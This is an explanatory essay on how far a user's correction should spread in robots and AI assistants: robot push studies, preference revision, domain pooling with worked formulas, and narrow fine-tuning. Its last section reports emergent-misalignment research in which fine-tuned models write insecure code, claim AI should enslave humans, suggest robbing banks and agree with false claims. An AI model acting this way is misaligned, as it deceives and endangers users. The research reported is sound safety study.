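The one-at-a-time robot did better on the harder task. On the easier one, it preserved the cup's angle, which was already right, but did worse on table distance, the only thing people had been asked to correct. The study doesn't isolate the cause, but some pushes may have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, as in the clumsy example, and so taught the robot nothing about the table. Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot was less likely to learn something they then had to undo, but they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching it. The study had twelve participants and used two or three easily understood features, so it can't show how well the rule would work with the hundreds of features in a shop's preference model.

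Instead of changing one weight, a robot can change none, like the conventional arm that gives way when pushed and then returns to its plan. In a separate study with ten people, Losey and colleagues found that this arm required more force and more time in contact than one that learned. A slightly broader response is to keep the path as the push changed it, but not update the weights. In a simulation where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop, this took more corrections and more effort than learning did, because each push mainly corrected the nearby part of the path.

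These comparisons favour learning partly because the robot had only one weight to adjust, so it couldn't adjust the wrong one. But they show that a robot's response to a correction can be too narrow. If a push teaches a robot to stay close to one table, it will also stay close to the next, as most people would want.

### Learning less when nothing explains the correction

The one-at-a-time rule changes a weight after any push, even if the robot has no weight for what the person cares about. Suppose the woman twists the arm to straighten the cup, but the robot's only feature is distance from the table. Her twist also moves the cup up or down a little, so the robot changes its weight on that distance, though she didn't intend to correct it.

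Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its known features explain a push, and learn little when they explain it badly. The estimate compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower will push mostly downwards. Someone straightening it will put most of their effort into movements that don't affect its height. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is

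$$\hat b = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest equivalent push, $k$ is the number of directions in which a push can vary, and $\lambda$ is how much the person is assumed to mind effort. This is the constant $b$ from the earlier formula for human error. Most systems fix it in advance, whereas this robot estimates it afresh for each correction.

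As a simplified example, suppose a push has a downward part and a sideways part, and only the downward part changes the cup's height. Let $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. A push of 3 down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10, and the smallest push with the same effect on the cup's height has a squared size of 9, so the confidence is 1. A push of 1 down and 3 sideways also has a squared size of 10, but the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 1, so the confidence is 0.11. The two pushes take the same effort, but only the first looks like an attempt to lower the cup.

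To interpret the confidence scores, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from twelve people whom they had told what to correct. They therefore knew which pushes the robot's features could explain, and could measure how the scores differed between those pushes and the rest. The robot uses that difference to estimate the probability that its features can explain a new push. It then multiplies the all-at-once change by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with this probability. For example, a multiplier of 0.9 would reduce a change of 0.3 to 0.27, and a multiplier of 0.1 would reduce it to 0.03. A robot could also respond to low confidence by stopping to ask what the person meant, or by ignoring the push.

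Twelve people then compared the method with one that always assumed the robot's features could explain a correction. They corrected either the cup's height or its angle, and the robot either had a feature for that property or didn't. When the robot lacked the feature, the new method produced a path whose features were closer to the desired ones, and its weights shifted less. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, though a study this small could miss a modest loss in performance from the new method.

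Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because learning less from a misunderstood push protects the rest of the task, but a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to hold it upright.

An act can also fit the wrong explanation. In another experiment, participants guided the arm by hand to show it how to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. Some of the paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of them the robot inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. As in the restaurant terrace example, two features changed together, but here the robot's model included only the wrong one.

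The opposite error occurred when people showed the robot how to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, as most people would, but the robot's feature gave the best score to a path that dropped at once and stayed low. A single demonstration therefore fitted poorly, even though the robot had the right feature. With all twelve demonstrations, it reached the right conclusion. Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing or that the robot has a poor model of how people move, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between the two.

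The laptop error is the more worrying one for preference models that learn from purchases. Concert tickets bought for a brother fit "enjoys heavy metal", so a check of this kind would probably accept them with high confidence. The check catches acts that no known preference explains, but a gift usually has a plausible but false explanation. The check also becomes weaker as the model can express more preferences, because some preference will then fit almost anything. Bobu and colleagues warn of this problem in robots. An assistant that can write any sentence about its user into a memory file should be especially prone to it, and only a larger and more varied record would expose the mistake.

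### Keeping as much of the old order as possible

A correction sometimes contradicts the system's existing model of a user's preferences, and the system cannot keep both in full. Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, ask how to give up as little as possible. In their example, a streaming service's profile of a viewer ranks an arthouse film ($a$) above a biopic ($b$), and the biopic above a comedy ($c$). The viewer then tells the service that the comedy is better than the arthouse film.

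The service can't simply reverse that one comparison and keep the rest, because the preferences may then form a cycle. If $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, no ranked list can represent all three preferences. Three orders put the comedy above the arthouse film. Haret and Wallner measure how far each is from the old order by counting the pairs that have switched places, which is called the Kendall tau distance.

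| New order | Pairs that switch places | Distance from the old order |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, arthouse film, biopic | $a$ and $c$; $b$ and $c$ | 2 |
| Biopic, comedy, arthouse film | $a$ and $c$; $a$ and $b$ | 2 |
| Comedy, biopic, arthouse film | all three | 3 |

The last order completely reverses the old one. It satisfies the viewer's statement but discards two comparisons when the service could have kept one of them, so Haret and Wallner reject it. The other two orders tie because each keeps one of the old comparisons, and the viewer's statement doesn't show which one to keep.

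One way to handle the tie is to store both orders until more evidence arrives. The service can't replace them with a shorter summary, because they agree only that the comedy beats the arthouse film, which is also true in the rejected reversal. If the service needs a single list, it needs a record of which old comparison was firmer. It can then start from the new statement and add the old comparisons back, firmest first, skipping any that would create a circle. Suppose four films are ranked $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$, and the firmest comparison is $a$ over $b$, followed by $b$ over $c$. If the new statement is that $c$ beats $a$, the service leaves $d$ last, restores $a$ over $b$, and skips $b$ over $c$ because it would create a circle. The result is $c$, $a$, $b$, $d$. Haret and Wallner prove that a set of axioms, together with a ranking of the old comparisons, characterizes this procedure.

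Which change is smallest depends on what the system stores. Suppose the service stores a separate score for each film, with 3 for the arthouse film, 2 for the biopic and 1 for the comedy. A Bradley-Terry update on the viewer's statement raises the comedy's score and lowers the arthouse film's by the same amount, and leaves the biopic's unchanged. When the comedy has just passed the arthouse film, their scores are about 2.01 and 1.99, with the biopic between them at 2, so the smallest adjustment to the scores has reversed the whole ranking.

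With the biopic at 2.5 instead, the resulting order is biopic, comedy, arthouse film, at a distance of 2. The system keeps the biopic ahead of the comedy, which was the wider of the two gaps. The sizes of the gaps can therefore substitute for the missing ranking if they are accurate, but they may not be after only a handful of choices.

The extended abstract is theoretical and includes no data from viewers. It also assumes that the new statement is true and takes priority over the old profile. If the viewer moved the comedy up because a nephew was staying for the weekend, minimal revision would still introduce an error into the profile, though the smallest one possible.

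### Confining a preference to similar tasks

For a writing assistant, the natural limit is to apply a correction only to the same kind of task. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues) studies an assistant that learns from the changes people make to its drafts before using them. People make these edits anyway, so collecting them costs the developer nothing.

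In each round the user supplies a task, such as an article to summarize. The assistant infers a preference from past edits and the present task, then writes a draft, which the user revises. The edit distance measures how much must change to turn the draft into the revision, and the goal is to keep its total over all rounds as low as possible.

In one example, the assistant summarizes an article on farming in a paragraph, and the user cuts it down to three bullet points without explaining why. The user may like bullet points everywhere, or only in summaries, or may need them for a slide that afternoon. Gao and colleagues list this ambiguity among the main difficulties of learning from edits, along with the fact that some preferences depend on context and may change over time. CIPHER, the method they proposed in 2024, therefore retrieves a preference learned from an edit only for similar tasks.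 It would use bullet points for the next article summary but still write a letter to a friend in prose.

Edit distance is useful because it penalizes an assistant for generalizing a correction either too little or too much. Suppose a user who wants bullet points in summaries but not in letters requests ten summaries and twenty letters, and switching a text between paragraphs and bullet points takes 30 changes. If the assistant never generalizes from an earlier edit, the user has to make 300 changes, all in the summaries. If it uses bullet points everywhere, the user has to make 600, all in the letters. If it uses them only in summaries, the user makes none. However, edit distance only counts the mistakes users bother to fix. When a user tolerates a slightly wrong letter, the total doesn't rise, so the measure provides no incentive to improve.

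The system also has to recognize when a new task is similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used similarity of meaning to decide whether a stored preference applied to a request, and it did badly. Comparing the new task with the task that produced the preference may work better instead, since two requests to summarize an article have a lot in common. But an e-mail to a client and an e-mail to a friend about the same football match may look just as similar, and the man who deleted the joke would want them treated differently.

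Another approach is to train a separate model to decide when a correction applies. SERAC, a 2022 method for correcting facts in language models, stores corrections outside the main model and uses a scope classifier to check each new question against them. If a correction applies, a second model answers using it. Otherwise, the original model answers. The same design could store preferences instead of facts, but the classifier would need to be very accurate, because most requests lie outside any one preference's scope. For the user with 100 requests a month, four of them about music, a classifier that recognized 90% of the music requests and wrongly let through 5% of the others would apply a music preference correctly 3.6 times a month and wrongly 4.8 times.

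Project memory, which ChatGPT and Claude both offer, leaves the choice of scope to the user. If someone plans a brother's birthday in a project of its own, a false note about heavy metal stays with the birthday plans. But few people would open a project for a single purchase, and inside a project the note can still affect every request. A walnut allergy, meanwhile, has to be entered in each project where food might come up. (Keeping stored text apart is also simpler than confining changes to a model's weights, which several domains may share.)

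### When the system picks the wrong scope

The objection to all these methods is that they must assume how widely the person meant a correction to apply, and a wrong assumption adds a new error to any already in the correction. With the clumsy push, for example, the robot assumed that the correction concerned only one feature, and so lost the useful part of it and kept the harmful part.

The objection is sound, but it also applies to broad learning. A rule that changes every weight, or applies a preference to every request, also sets a scope, the widest one available. The choice of scope should depend on how likely each error is and how much harm it would do.

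Suppose someone makes a correction in one of ten domains. The system can leave nine domains without a change they need, by keeping a general preference narrow, or make nine unwanted changes, by spreading a preference that applies only to the first domain. If the two errors are equally harmful, spreading the correction is better whenever the preference is more likely than not to be general. If an unwanted change is four times as harmful as a missing one, because people are slow to trace it, spreading is better only when the chance of a general preference exceeds 80%. With a food allergy, a missing change is the more harmful error. If it is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20%, and a sensible system would apply a correction about a walnut allergy everywhere at once and then check.

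The case for narrow adjustment rests heavily on the claim that broad errors are harder to notice and undo, which the robot studies only partly support. Participants did report less undoing with both of the more cautious methods, but they were watching a single robot arm for a few seconds at a time and knew exactly what it should do. A person whose assistant has changed its tone across several kinds of writing is much less able to spot the error. The claim is therefore more plausible for assistants than for robots, but these experiments don't test it for assistants.

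Limiting what a correction may change is different from interpreting it in isolation, which can lead to serious errors. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), nine people redirected two robot arms that were carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong place. Participants could push only one arm at a time, so the first push moved one arm towards the right place but stretched or squeezed the bag, and a push on the other arm restored its shape. A robot that interpreted each push separately inferred from the first that the bag's shape didn't matter.

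The robot had to pick the person's true preferences from three candidates, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Treating each push as independent was 31% accurate, and comparing only the final path with the original was 53% accurate. The best method considered the whole sequence and was 82% accurate. For each candidate, it added up how good the path was after every push, subtracted the effort spent, and compared the total with that of the best sequence of pushes someone with those preferences could have made. If the person didn't care about the bag's shape, the push that restores it would be wasted effort, so that push makes this candidate less likely.

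This experiment did not test the one-at-a-time rule, but it suggests that the rule, like the method in the experiment, is wrong to treat each correction as complete. People often fix one thing by temporarily disturbing another. A writer may delete a joke from the opening of an e-mail to move it to the end. An assistant that updates right after the deletion wrongly learns that the writer didn't want the joke. It would need to wait for the finished message to learn that the joke was only in the wrong place.

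A system can limit the harm from a bad guess by treating the scope of a correction as provisional. To do this, it has to store the correction and its setting as well as the conclusion it drew. The assistant could begin by leaving jokes out of e-mails to that one client, and extend the change if the man deletes another joke from a message to someone else, unless a single event, such as a funeral both clients attended, explains both deletions. The assistant could also ask him whether he wants fewer jokes with this client or with all of them. His answer would settle the question when several more deletions might not, but being asked after every edit would soon bother him more than the jokes did.

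## Learning each domain separately or pooling them

An assistant can decide in advance how widely its corrections apply by keeping a separate estimate of the user's preferences for each domain. An odd observation about cooking then doesn't affect the estimate for travel. But it affects the cooking estimate more than it would affect a pooled one, because each separate estimate rests on less data.

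### One wrong observation in sixty

Suppose an assistant estimates how much detail a user likes in its answers by averaging observations, each a number on the same scale. It has ten observations in each of six domains, such as cooking, travel and work e-mail. One cooking observation is too high by $d$ because the user was asking on behalf of a friend who likes long explanations.

| | All 60 observations pooled | Each domain separate |
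|---|---|---|
| Error in cooking | $d/60$ | $d/10$ |
| Error in each other domain | $d/60$ | 0 |
| Sum of absolute errors | $d/10$ | $d/10$ |
| Sum of squared errors | $d^2/600$ | $d^2/100$ |

Separating the domains leaves the total error unchanged but concentrates it in one domain. If harm grows with the square of the error, the result is six times worse than pooling.

Squared error may be the wrong measure, though, because it leaves out the work of tracing and undoing a fault, which is greater when the fault is in six domains. If $d$ is 3, pooling makes every estimate wrong by 0.05. The user may never notice an error of that size, and in that case pooling has made the unusual observation harmless.

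### When separation still wins

So far the user has wanted the same amount of detail everywhere. Now let the true preference vary between domains with variance $t^2$, and let single observations scatter around the truth with variance $s^2$. With $k$ domains and $n$ observations in each, the average squared error of separate estimates is

$$E_{\text{separate}} = \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{kn^2}.$$

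The first term is ordinary noise, and the second is the odd observation's squared error, $d^2/n^2$, spread over the $k$ domains. For one pooled estimate the average is

$$E_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{s^2}{kn} + \frac{d^2}{k^2n^2} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,t^2.$$

Both of the earlier terms are now $k$ times smaller, but there is a new one, because an overall average is wrong for any domain that differs from it. Subtracting one expression from the other leaves a common factor of $(k-1)/k$, which cancels. Separation wins when

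$$t^2 > \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{kn^2}.$$

With $s = 1$, $d = 3$ and the six domains above, the threshold is 0.1 + 0.015 = 0.115. This corresponds to a between-domain standard deviation of 0.34, about a third of the scatter of single observations.

Without the odd observation, the threshold would be 0.1. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, derive the same switch point for organisations, such as hospitals, deciding whether to combine their statistical models. In their example, the noise variance is 10, the variance between participants is 1, and there are three participants. With 5 observations each, every participant has an expected squared error of 2 alone and 1.3 when all three pool. With 25 each, the errors are 0.4 and 0.8, so pooling increases the error.

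The odd observation raises the threshold, so the risk of gifts and slips is a reason to pool domains. The effect is small here, but it grows when data are scarce. With two observations per domain, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875. On this measure, the reason to separate domains is that the user really wants different things in them.

### Pooling part of the way

The assistant doesn't have to choose between the extremes. It can give a weight $w$ to the domain's own average and $1-w$ to the average over all domains. This is shrinkage again, towards the user's own overall average instead of other people's. If we leave out the odd observation, the error is

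$$E(w) = \frac{s^2}{kn} + \frac{k-1}{k}\left[w^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\,t^2\right],$$

and it is smallest at

$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}.$$

A mixture has a lower error than either extreme because of the squares. A small step from complete separation ($w = 1$) towards pooling noticeably reduces the noise, while the error from ignoring real differences starts at zero and grows slowly. A small step from complete pooling towards separation helps in the same way. The table applies this weight to the six domains and includes the odd observation of $d = 3$ in the errors.

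| Variance between domains, $t^2$ | Weight $w$ | Error if separate | Error if pooled | Error if partly pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.115 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 0.115 | 0.53 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.115 | 0.436 | 0.097 |

In the middle row, where separate learning and full pooling have the same error, partial pooling cuts the error by about 40%. With partial pooling, the unusual observation shifts the cooking estimate by 0.18 and the estimate for each other domain by 0.02.

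Donahue and Kleinberg prove that some pooling, with the best weight, always gives a lower expected error than no pooling. They also let each participant weight every other participant separately, which helps when some have far more data. In one example, three participants have 30 observations each and a fourth has 300. The error for the three with less data is 0.333 when each learns alone, 0.280 with a single shared average, and 0.269 with separate weights. An assistant that has a user's long music history but only a few travel bookings is in a similar position.

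These are averages over many possible sets of preferences, and a particular domain can do worse. If $w$ is 0.5 and the user's true preference in one domain lies 2 points from the overall average, partial pooling pulls that estimate 1 point in the wrong direction. The assistant also has to estimate $t^2$, and can do so only roughly from six averages. An odd observation makes this estimate worse because it raises the measured variance between domains by $d^2/(kn^2)$. The assistant mistakes this for a real difference in taste and pools less, when it should pool slightly more. In the middle row, the best weight is 0.50 after allowing for the odd observation, but the inflated variance would give about 0.57.

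### What the averages leave out

This comparison treats an error as equally harmful in every domain. Suppose the wrong level of detail matters much more in medical answers than in the other five domains. With $d = 3$, pooling adds 0.0025 to the squared error in every domain, while separation adds 0.09 only in cooking. Pooling then does more harm overall if a medical error is more than 31 times as serious as an error in any other domain. That ratio is plausible for a preference that affects medication or money.

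A neural network also does not necessarily dilute an odd example the way an average does. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 strange texts, built around 12 keywords, one at a time into the training data of language models. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model became more likely to describe sand, skin and polluted water as vermilion. Presenting a text three times, 20 batches of training data apart, was enough to produce this pattern.

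The effect was substantial when the keyword was surprising (the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand) and slight otherwise. It was much weaker, though still present, when the test question concerned another theme, such as jobs instead of colours. The error therefore mostly affected related questions, and the number of other examples doesn't predict its strength. Sun and colleagues could also reduce it without separating domains. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut their measure of spillover by a median of 96% in Google's PaLM 2, and the model still learned the text. Their texts contain odd facts and associations, not preferences, so the formula for $w$ is at best a rough guide to a fine-tuned assistant.

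### Preferences written as rules

The calculation does not determine $t^2$, which depends on how people behave. Three recent studies are relevant, although none measures it directly.

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that asks a user a few questions and turns the answers into a short list of written rules. A language model then applies those rules to every later decision. In simulations with invented users, CLIPR chose the preferred option in 83.3% of ambiguous kitchen requests, compared with 50.3% for models given no information about the user. The figures were 47.8% and 28.0% for putting household objects away, and 67.1% and 30.8% for fetching them.

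Thirty people then tried the system on 55 requests. Fourteen of the requests resembled the ones it had used to learn their preferences. The other 41 changed who was present, the time of day or the objects, or were set outside the kitchen.

| Method | What it keeps | Familiar requests | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | Written rules | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE | The conversation itself | 69.5% | 85.3% |
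| CIPHER | Preferences inferred from corrections | 61.4% | 80.5% |

Hyk and Saisubramanian's study shows that a written rule can carry a preference into a new setting where the preference still holds. It doesn't measure how often preferences hold across domains, so it isn't evidence that they hardly vary. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume throughout that preferences are stable, and they wrote each new request to preserve the preference under test. All three methods also did better on the new requests, but those requests were probably easier.

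In one exchange from the study, the system asked whether the user liked drinks with a meal hot or cold. The user answered that they should always be cold, and the resulting rule was "Always serve drinks cold." The rule leaves out the meal, so it also applies to morning coffee.

CLIPR has a safeguard that would be missing if each domain were learned entirely separately. It accepts a revised rule only if the revision doesn't lower accuracy on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, the system accepted 8 of 33 proposed revisions, and accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without the check. The check uses evidence from one situation to catch errors in another, which is a benefit of pooling that the averages don't capture, though it would still accept a false rule about something the user has never judged.

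### Lasting traits and passing circumstances

In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate the stable part of a user's preferences from the rest, whereas CLIPR assumes that preferences are stable. Their method converts a user's past choices into lists of numbers, then replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook that all users share. The codebook has 256 entries for PRISM, the collection of ratings of language-model answers, and 64 for Chatbot Arena. The entries are meant to represent lasting traits. The model combines them with the current conversation to predict what the user will choose in it.

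A judging model predicted 59.4% of choices on PRISM with the resulting description of the user, and 56.3% without it. On Chatbot Arena the figures were 66.1% and 64.4%, a difference well within the margin of error of about four points.

The more relevant result is that accuracy was lower on conversations unlike the user's earlier ones than on conversations that resembled them. The drop was 4.3 percentage points for EpiPersona, and 17.8 and 14.4 points for two methods that summarize the user in text. We would expect a drop if preferences vary with the situation, but unfamiliar conversations may also be harder to predict, so we can't use the drop to measure $t^2$. EpiPersona's smaller drop suggests that much of the apparent difference between domains comes from the choice of representation.

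### Training on one domain and testing on another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measured transfer in fine-tuned language models. In their main test, the models learned from people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had to summarize news articles. Each model's score was how often GPT-5-nano preferred its summary to a human-written one.

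| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pretraining only | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Example summaries from Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Reddit examples, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Reddit examples, then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Examples from both domains, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 87.7% | 68.5% | 19.2 |

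GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model generate several answers to each request and reinforces those that a reward model scores above the group's average. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, specialise too much in the training domain, and that GRPO avoids this.

The table supports a milder reading. The gap was already 29.0 points before any of this training. DPO on Reddit preferences also raised the news score by 22 points, nearly three quarters of its 30-point gain on Reddit. When the model had seen example news summaries first, the gains were 11 and 26 points. GRPO's small gap mostly reflects how little it improved the Reddit summaries, since its news score is practically the same as DPO's. A good deal of what the model learned from Reddit preferences was therefore useful for news too. (A second model,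 OLMo-3-7B, behaved differently: DPO after Reddit examples alone barely changed either score.)

Preferences from the news domain itself helped more. DPO on synthetic news preferences generated by a larger model gave a news score of 78.5%. The same procedure with Reddit data gave 62.9%, so most of the benefit came from the domain and not from the larger model's quality. Using only a tenth of the synthetic news data still gave 77.1%. This is roughly consistent with the partial-pooling formula, in which a modest amount of a domain's own data helps a lot when domains differ. However, the resulting summaries were repetitive. About 10% followed a single template that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of those written by people.

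In another test, the models learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered cooking questions. The gap between the two domains almost vanished, with scores of 60.7% and 61.5% after DPO. But DPO had hardly changed the scores in either domain, and the judge had overlooked answers written in the wrong style for the subject. For example, when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model gave an engineer's account of fat, smoke and fire. The cooking score fell to 57.6% with a judge instructed to penalize this mismatch.

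The last test concerned safety, and Karouzos and colleagues infer from it that learning to refuse requests about cybercrime doesn't carry over to violence. The evidence is weak, because the training barely taught the model to refuse cybercrime requests. With GRPO, the share of safe answers rose from 38.4% to 43.9% for cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% for violence.

Every result here concerns preferences that many people share, and each test measured transfer in only one direction. One person's preferences might vary either more or less between domains than a group's do.

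### An allergy and a joke

A single value of $t^2$ may not suit even one person, because some preferences vary between domains and others don't. For a walnut allergy, the variance between food domains is zero, so the formula gives complete pooling.

Averaging would still be the wrong way to pool an allergy. Suppose a user mentions a walnut allergy once, while asking for a recipe, and the assistant counts her silence in the other five domains as evidence that walnuts are fine there. Averaging would cut the weight of her statement to one-sixth, whether or not it was true. Her silence is missing data, so the assistant should apply the statement at full strength wherever food comes up. If the allergy turns out to be her brother's, however, this approach carries the error into every food request.

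A taste for jokes, by contrast, may be strong in messages to friends and absent in letters to a court. If the variance between domains is 1 and the assistant has ten observations in each, with $s = 1$ as before, the formula gives the domain's own record a weight of 0.91.

The assistant has to estimate the variance for each preference, and ideally for each user, because a preference such as brevity may well carry over for one person and not for another. The prompts in *EpiPersona* instead sort preferences in advance, classing personality, values and identity as stable, and style and intent as dependent on the situation. This would put jokes in the right class. But the paper's opening example takes a preference for concise replies, which is surely a matter of style, as a sign of a lasting trait that appears in both work and shopping.

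Current language models don't seem to make this distinction well. Yoon and colleagues conclude from their tests with formal letters that models adjust how strongly they apply preferences in general, but don't choose which ones to apply. In the calculation, this amounts to using the same $w$ for walnuts and jokes.

Even the right variance doesn't help with the first request in a new domain. With no observations there, $s^2/n$ is infinite and $w$ is zero, so the formula falls back on the user's overall average. If the user jokes with friends all day, the assistant would then put a joke in their first letter to the tax office. Nothing in the record of the user's behaviour would prevent this, so the assistant has to know how people usually write to tax offices and give that more weight than anything it has learned about this user elsewhere.

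## Whether fine-tuning on narrow data has narrow effects

Keeping a separate estimate of a user's preferences for each domain prevents an error about cooking from affecting travel, but a fine-tuned language model uses largely the same weights for both. In domain-confined fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further and tries to limit the effects to one domain. The developer can restrict the training data, limit which parameters training can change, penalize changes elsewhere, or add a gate that controls when the new behaviour applies.

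Researchers call fine-tuning "narrow" when the training data cover one kind of task, when training changes few parameters, or when behaviour changes in only one domain. A developer can choose the data and the parameters in advance, but neither choice guarantees narrow effects, so the developer has to measure them.

### Few parameters can change every answer

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model cheaply by training only a small adapter. In the smallest version, with rank 1, the adapter for a weight matrix $W$ consists of two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$. If $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at that point in the network, the layer's output changes from $Wx$ to

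$$Wx + b\,(a\cdot x).$$

A rank-one adapter for a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 8,000 numbers, compared with the matrix's 16 million weights. But the adapter acts on every input $x$, adding the same list $b$ to the output in proportion to $a \cdot x$. An adapter trained on cooking requests has little effect on travel requests only if $a \cdot x$ is close to zero for them, and training on cooking data does not ensure that.

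Experiments confirm that narrow training can have broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that this can happen even with a single rank-1 adapter. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites work that produced such effects in a model of only half a billion parameters, with rank-1 adapters in a few layers. Removing a small adapter does restore the original model exactly, which is an advantage for a personalized assistant.

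### Insecure code and bad advice about cars

The best-known evidence on narrow data comes from harmful examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. As the researchers expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AI systems should enslave humans.

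On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human values, while none of the original model's were. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. Because they selected the questions, the percentages don't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

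Researchers at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time and tested it with 44 prompts. Training on incorrect answers in any of the eight subjects led to a similar degree of broad misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from the model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original model's answers included freelancing and selling valuables, while the fine-tuned model's included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

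Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not have this effect, so narrow data alone don't explain it. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for instance to teach a security class. The request gave a reason for the code to be insecure, and the model did not become broadly misaligned in a similar way. By analogy, training on a purchase might do less damage if the record shows that it was a present for a brother, but this is a guess, since the experiment concerned code.

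### Harmless data can spread too

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) reports a case closer to a user's shopping history than insecure code is. Several language models trained on expressions of unpopular aesthetic preferences became broadly misaligned, although the data contained nothing obviously harmful. Further experiments to isolate the cause pointed to the unpopularity of the preferences. This complicates personalization, because a user's unpopular tastes are among the things a general model is least likely to get right without training on them.

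Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found that harmless data taught a small Google model, Gemma-2b-it, to agree with users too readily. They trained it to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the model confirmed it. After training, the model confirmed more false claims about divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine, even when it answered the same question correctly when asked directly. The increase was larger for other mathematics than for capitals and medicine.

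This is the same fault as in the restaurant terrace example. In the training data, a correct proposal and an agreeing reply always came together, so nothing showed the model that it should agree only when the proposal was correct. The training also made the model better at calculating remainders, a skill that the data used but never mentioned. A method that blocked all spillover would have prevented that improvement too.

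In another of their experiments, the effect was total. They taught a Gemma model to name a colour from the position of a point and a trigger word, which it did with 100% accuracy. Then they trained it to swap two colours when the trigger word named a positive emotion. The model learned the swap, but its accuracy with every other category of word dropped to zero. (The task is artificial, and the model was small, so the result shows what can happen and not what usually does.)

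In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but training on the most upvoted answers also caused some. Zhang and colleagues also mention a related phenomenon called weird generalization, in which training on narrow behaviour leads to broader behaviour. In a harmless example, training on archaic bird names led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century.

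### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

A small calculation shows why training a model on one domain may change its behaviour in others. Suppose the model's tendency to answer car questions in a certain way is the sum of a weight $w_0$ that affects every domain and a weight $w_{\text{car}}$ that affects only cars. Both start at zero, and the training data require their sum to rise to 1.

Ordinary training changes the shared weight and the car weight equally, since each contributes equally to the sum. Both end at 0.5, so the tendency rises by 0.5 in every other domain. This is also the smallest change that fits the data, measured by the sum of the squared weights. Changing both weights gives $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, while changing only the car weight gives $1^2 = 1$. The narrow solution therefore requires a larger change but fits the car data no better.

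Something similar seems to happen in real models. Soligo and others, as summarized by Kaczér and colleagues, found that a model needed smaller weight changes to become broadly misaligned than to become misaligned in only one domain, and that the broad solution was more stable. Researchers disagree about what the shared component consists of.

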